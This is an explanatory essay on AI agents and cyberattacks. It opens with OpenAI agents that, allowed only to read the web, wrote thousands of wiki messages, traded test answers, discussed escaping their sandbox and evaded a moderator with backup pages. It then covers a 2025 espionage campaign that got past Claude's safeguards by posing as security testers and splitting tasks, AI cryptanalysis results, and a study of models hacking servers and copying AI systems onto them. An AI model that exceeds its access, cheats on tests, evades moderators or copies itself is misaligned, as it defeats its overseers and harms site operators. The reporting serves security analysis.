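Another group of agents had already cooperated on a few public wikis, where they left about 18,000 messages under more than 3,700 names between May 11 and June 22. Most of the activity was on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site for programmers. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, discovered it in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent behaviour. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* summarises the report that they and two colleagues published on September 4.

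These agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it. They used the wiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Agents will sometimes seek each other out for something as ordinary as a test answer, so the hacking in ExploitGym can't be the whole explanation for the cooperation in July. It also doesn't look as though they were acting out a story about a swarm, since they used the word "swarm" in only three posts, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

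The wiki also shows how hard it is for one person to keep up with many agents. A volunteer moderator spent part of every evening deleting pages by hand. According to figures in Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day for several days in June, while the agents created about 400 a day. The agents also noticed a pattern in the deletions and set up backup pages. They stopped writing on June 22, but the moderator needed another five weeks to clean up.

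At first, the evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial, as TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* pointed out. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, but anyone can choose such a name or rent such a server. Before the report came out, OpenAI said it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

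OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved, though not that they wrote all 18,000 messages. Its statement of September 5, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident' after its agents were discovered* (2026), described the incident as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. It said that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it was working on one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the Hugging Face attack as the most severe such incident the company has found.

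Other people soon found more sites. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents used, and that he was sharing new sites within hours. Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional sites. The similarity between copies helps them understand one another, but it also makes them easier to trace, because someone who has learned the habits of a few can search for the rest.

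Agents that leave traces in the same place don't always begin to cooperate. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has also reported unauthorised edits that it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that some agents wrote notes about their tasks in a shared note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that they used its systems to coordinate.

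## Whether AI cyberattacks use new methods or old ones faster

An attacker can copy every step of a method from human hackers and still gain from an AI system's speed, low price and numbers. Hugging Face's team made much the same point about the July 2026 attack. Much of the debate still treats following a human playbook and using machine advantages as opposites.

Cyberattacks are a good case to study because people have been running them with AI agents since at least 2025 and defenders have studied the results. People chose the goal in most of these attacks, so the attacks are better evidence of what AI adds to a plan than of how an AI system would plan by itself.

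### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

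People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Claude did most of the work in between, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure doesn't reflect how important each task was. Choosing whom to spy on may take an operator a few minutes, but it determines the purpose of all the other work.

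At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, several every second. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on it. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. This slowed the group down because the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the campaign is more than a year old, and newer models may need less checking.

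Almost none of the methods were new. The group relied mainly on free tools that professional security testers use, and its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. It got past Claude's safety training with an old confidence trick, posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing a client's defences. It also split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent individually. An analyst who knew the history of espionage could have predicted the motive, the targets and the false identities, but probably not how many networks a few operators could attack at once.

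### The British assessment of November 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, reached a similar conclusion about a much larger set of attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Many of the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built for security testing that direct AI agents to look for ways into a network. Attackers reportedly used one of these, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October.

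The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't get elsewhere. Compared with people working without them, the tools were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. The agency thought good ordinary security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

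The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect. The pensions officer's second list would pick up this noise. The NCSC warned, however, that future frameworks might be stealthier.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the NCSC's recommended defences. They include repairing weaknesses and taking services off the public internet, which make each attempt less likely to work, and limiting how many requests one account can make, which reduces the number of attempts. The NCSC also suggests planting decoys where no legitimate user would go, to raise an alarm and waste an agent's time.

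An agency that learns about attacks from victims will hear less about those that are quiet or unusual, so it may have missed some new methods. But attackers had little need for new methods. In the year to August 2026, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began through one of four well-known routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. If old methods work this well, even a system with no attachment to human habits would have good reason to use them.

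The NCSC had predicted something similar in an earlier forecast. It said that AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on known weaknesses by 2027, but it expected the most significant change to come from AI that helps to find new flaws.

### A plan's content, and its pace and number

A threat model should describe what an attacker does, such as trying stolen passwords or impersonating a colleague, separately from how quickly and how many times the attacker does it. Human history is a good guide to the methods used in the attacks described so far, but a poor guide to their speed and number, because human attackers were slower and far fewer.

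Suppose that a method of attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Five people try it once each, and then 5,000 agents do the same. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the probability of at least one success is:

five people: 1 − 0.999^5 = 0.5 percent

5,000 agents: 1 − 0.999^5000 = 99.3 percent

The method is the same whether people or agents use it. But if a security team was right to ignore it when only people used it, and still ignored it once agents did, the agents would almost certainly break in.

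The result depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. The method might succeed once in 1,000 attempts because one system in 1,000 has a forgotten password. If agents attack 5,000 randomly chosen systems, their attempts are nearly independent. If they all attack the same system, 5,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, because that system either has the forgotten password or doesn't. Large numbers of attempts therefore help a thief who will accept any target more than a plotter who needs to break into a particular ministry.

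Copies of one model may also repeat one another's mistakes. If the 5,000 agents fall into 50 groups, and the agents in each group act identically, they make only 50 distinct attempts.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5 people, independent attempts | 0.5% |
| 5,000 agents, independent attempts | 99.3% |
| 5,000 agents in 50 groups that act identically | 4.9% |
| 5,000 agents attacking one system that may lack the weakness | 0.1% |
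| 5,000 independent attempts, after repairs cut the success rate to 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 50 independent attempts, after limits on requests block the rest | 4.9% |

The last two rows suggest why the NCSC still has so much confidence in ordinary defences. Making each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed has about the same effect as blocking 99 percent of attempts, and an organisation can do both.

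Working faster and in greater numbers can also change what attackers plan, because it changes what is worth trying. Suppose an attempt costs $200 when a person makes it and $1 when an agent does, and one in 1,000 attempts succeeds. Each success then costs $200,000 on average with people and $1,000 with agents. Targeting victims worth $10,000 each would lose money for a human gang but make money for whoever runs the agents. Such plans are rare in the history of crime because they were unprofitable, so an analyst who relies on that history may leave them out.

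### New results in cryptography

An AI system that finds a forgotten password is using an old method. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, offers better candidates for new ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in the mathematical design of cryptographic algorithms. The flaws it had previously found in cryptographic software were programmers' mistakes in using such algorithms.

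The more important discovery concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry that made the scheme much weaker. Finding a secret key in the smallest test version had been thought to take about 2^64 operations. The new attack needs about 2^38, roughly 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from the US process for choosing new standards.

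This is the best documented case of AI going beyond flaws that people already knew how to find, because specialists had examined the same design and missed the problem. It is still a weakness in one scheme, but it would be a new class of weakness if the same idea also broke other schemes that people had thought safe.

Google DeepMind's November 2026 work on RSA, a much older method of encryption and signing, had more human help. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers made it easier to forge signatures and to break 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. According to the Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), the signature attack was 1,600 times better than the previous best, and when an attacker breaks many keys together, the average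 work needed for each additional key fell by a factor of 30.

That article also names researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria as partners, and describes short rounds of checking that specialists controlled. The agents found new algorithms, but for kinds of attack cryptographers already knew. Because experts were involved throughout, the RSA work is weaker evidence than the HAWK work of what a model can discover alone.

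On November 30, Anthropic released further papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic said its new algorithm had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in both standards, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. But the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use, and it beats earlier methods only on much larger keys.

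Two days later, the US National Security Agency issued an advisory about cryptography. It called discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes the warnings to advances that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published. If that is right, AI has found more than the public results show.

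*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI and codebreaking, argues that AI agents already devise new attack techniques rather than only recombining known ones, though they stall on harder problems unless researchers build special support around them. According to the paper, codebreaking suits AI well because the goals are exact and a computer can check an answer immediately. Politics rarely offers these conditions, so the discovery of a new attack on a digital signature scheme gives little reason to expect that AI will also find new ways to win over a parliament.

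The NCSC found no new methods in the attacks it studied, even though AI had already produced some in research. Part of the reason may be that many attackers use cheap open models, which are less capable than the best ones. An attacker who can log in with a leaked password also has little reason to break a cipher.

### Models that copied AI systems to other machines

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether models could break into a machine and set up a working AI system on it. Each agent had to find a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable website, take control of the server behind it, copy a model's files there, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

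| Model | Released | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 also refused the task in 46 other runs. If these counted as failures, its success rate would be about 15 percent.

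Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it copied the model's files in only eight and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.6 was much better at the long technical job that came after the break-in. Better hacking methods, new or old, therefore can't explain the Claude models' improvement from 6 to 81 percent.

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model whose files anyone can download. They couldn't copy themselves because they had no access to their own files. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

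Human attackers have long used worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to another. AI added the ability to work out a different way into each machine. The plan and its steps were familiar, since each weakness was of a common kind, but a traditional worm with one built-in way in would have stopped at the first machine that lacked the right flaw.

Such a population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it. At a 33 percent success rate, a copy needs about three attempts to replace itself, and at 6 percent it needs about 17. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. They compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, but an attack that repeatedly moves large files and starts AI models may be easier to notice than a typical intrusion.

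The study doesn't show whether a model would think of copying itself, because the researchers told the agents to do it. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. But the agents chose some of their methods themselves. A few, mostly running on Opus 4.6, downloaded the open model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

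### From test targets to defended networks

Air and colleagues tested their agents on easy targets. Each site had one simple weakness and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The sites had no system to block repeated requests or detect intruders, and the agents knew the target's address from the start. On the open internet, an agent would first have to find a vulnerable server that could run the model, and few servers have enough memory and suitable processors. The 81 percent success rate on these targets therefore doesn't measure an agent's chance of spreading to a company's network.

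For a later test, the AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted weakness. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July attack, never did. The newer models found routes that the network's builders hadn't planned. That takes more than repeating a known attack, though a new route can consist entirely of familiar kinds of weakness.

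The developers' usual safeguards against hacking were off during this test, and the network was not a perfect copy of a working one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A real team can cut off a machine, cancel a password or change the network during an attack, so a route that worked earlier may stop working.

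But Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He gave organisations mostly the same advice as before AI, such as protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. The main change is that he now wants them to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days.
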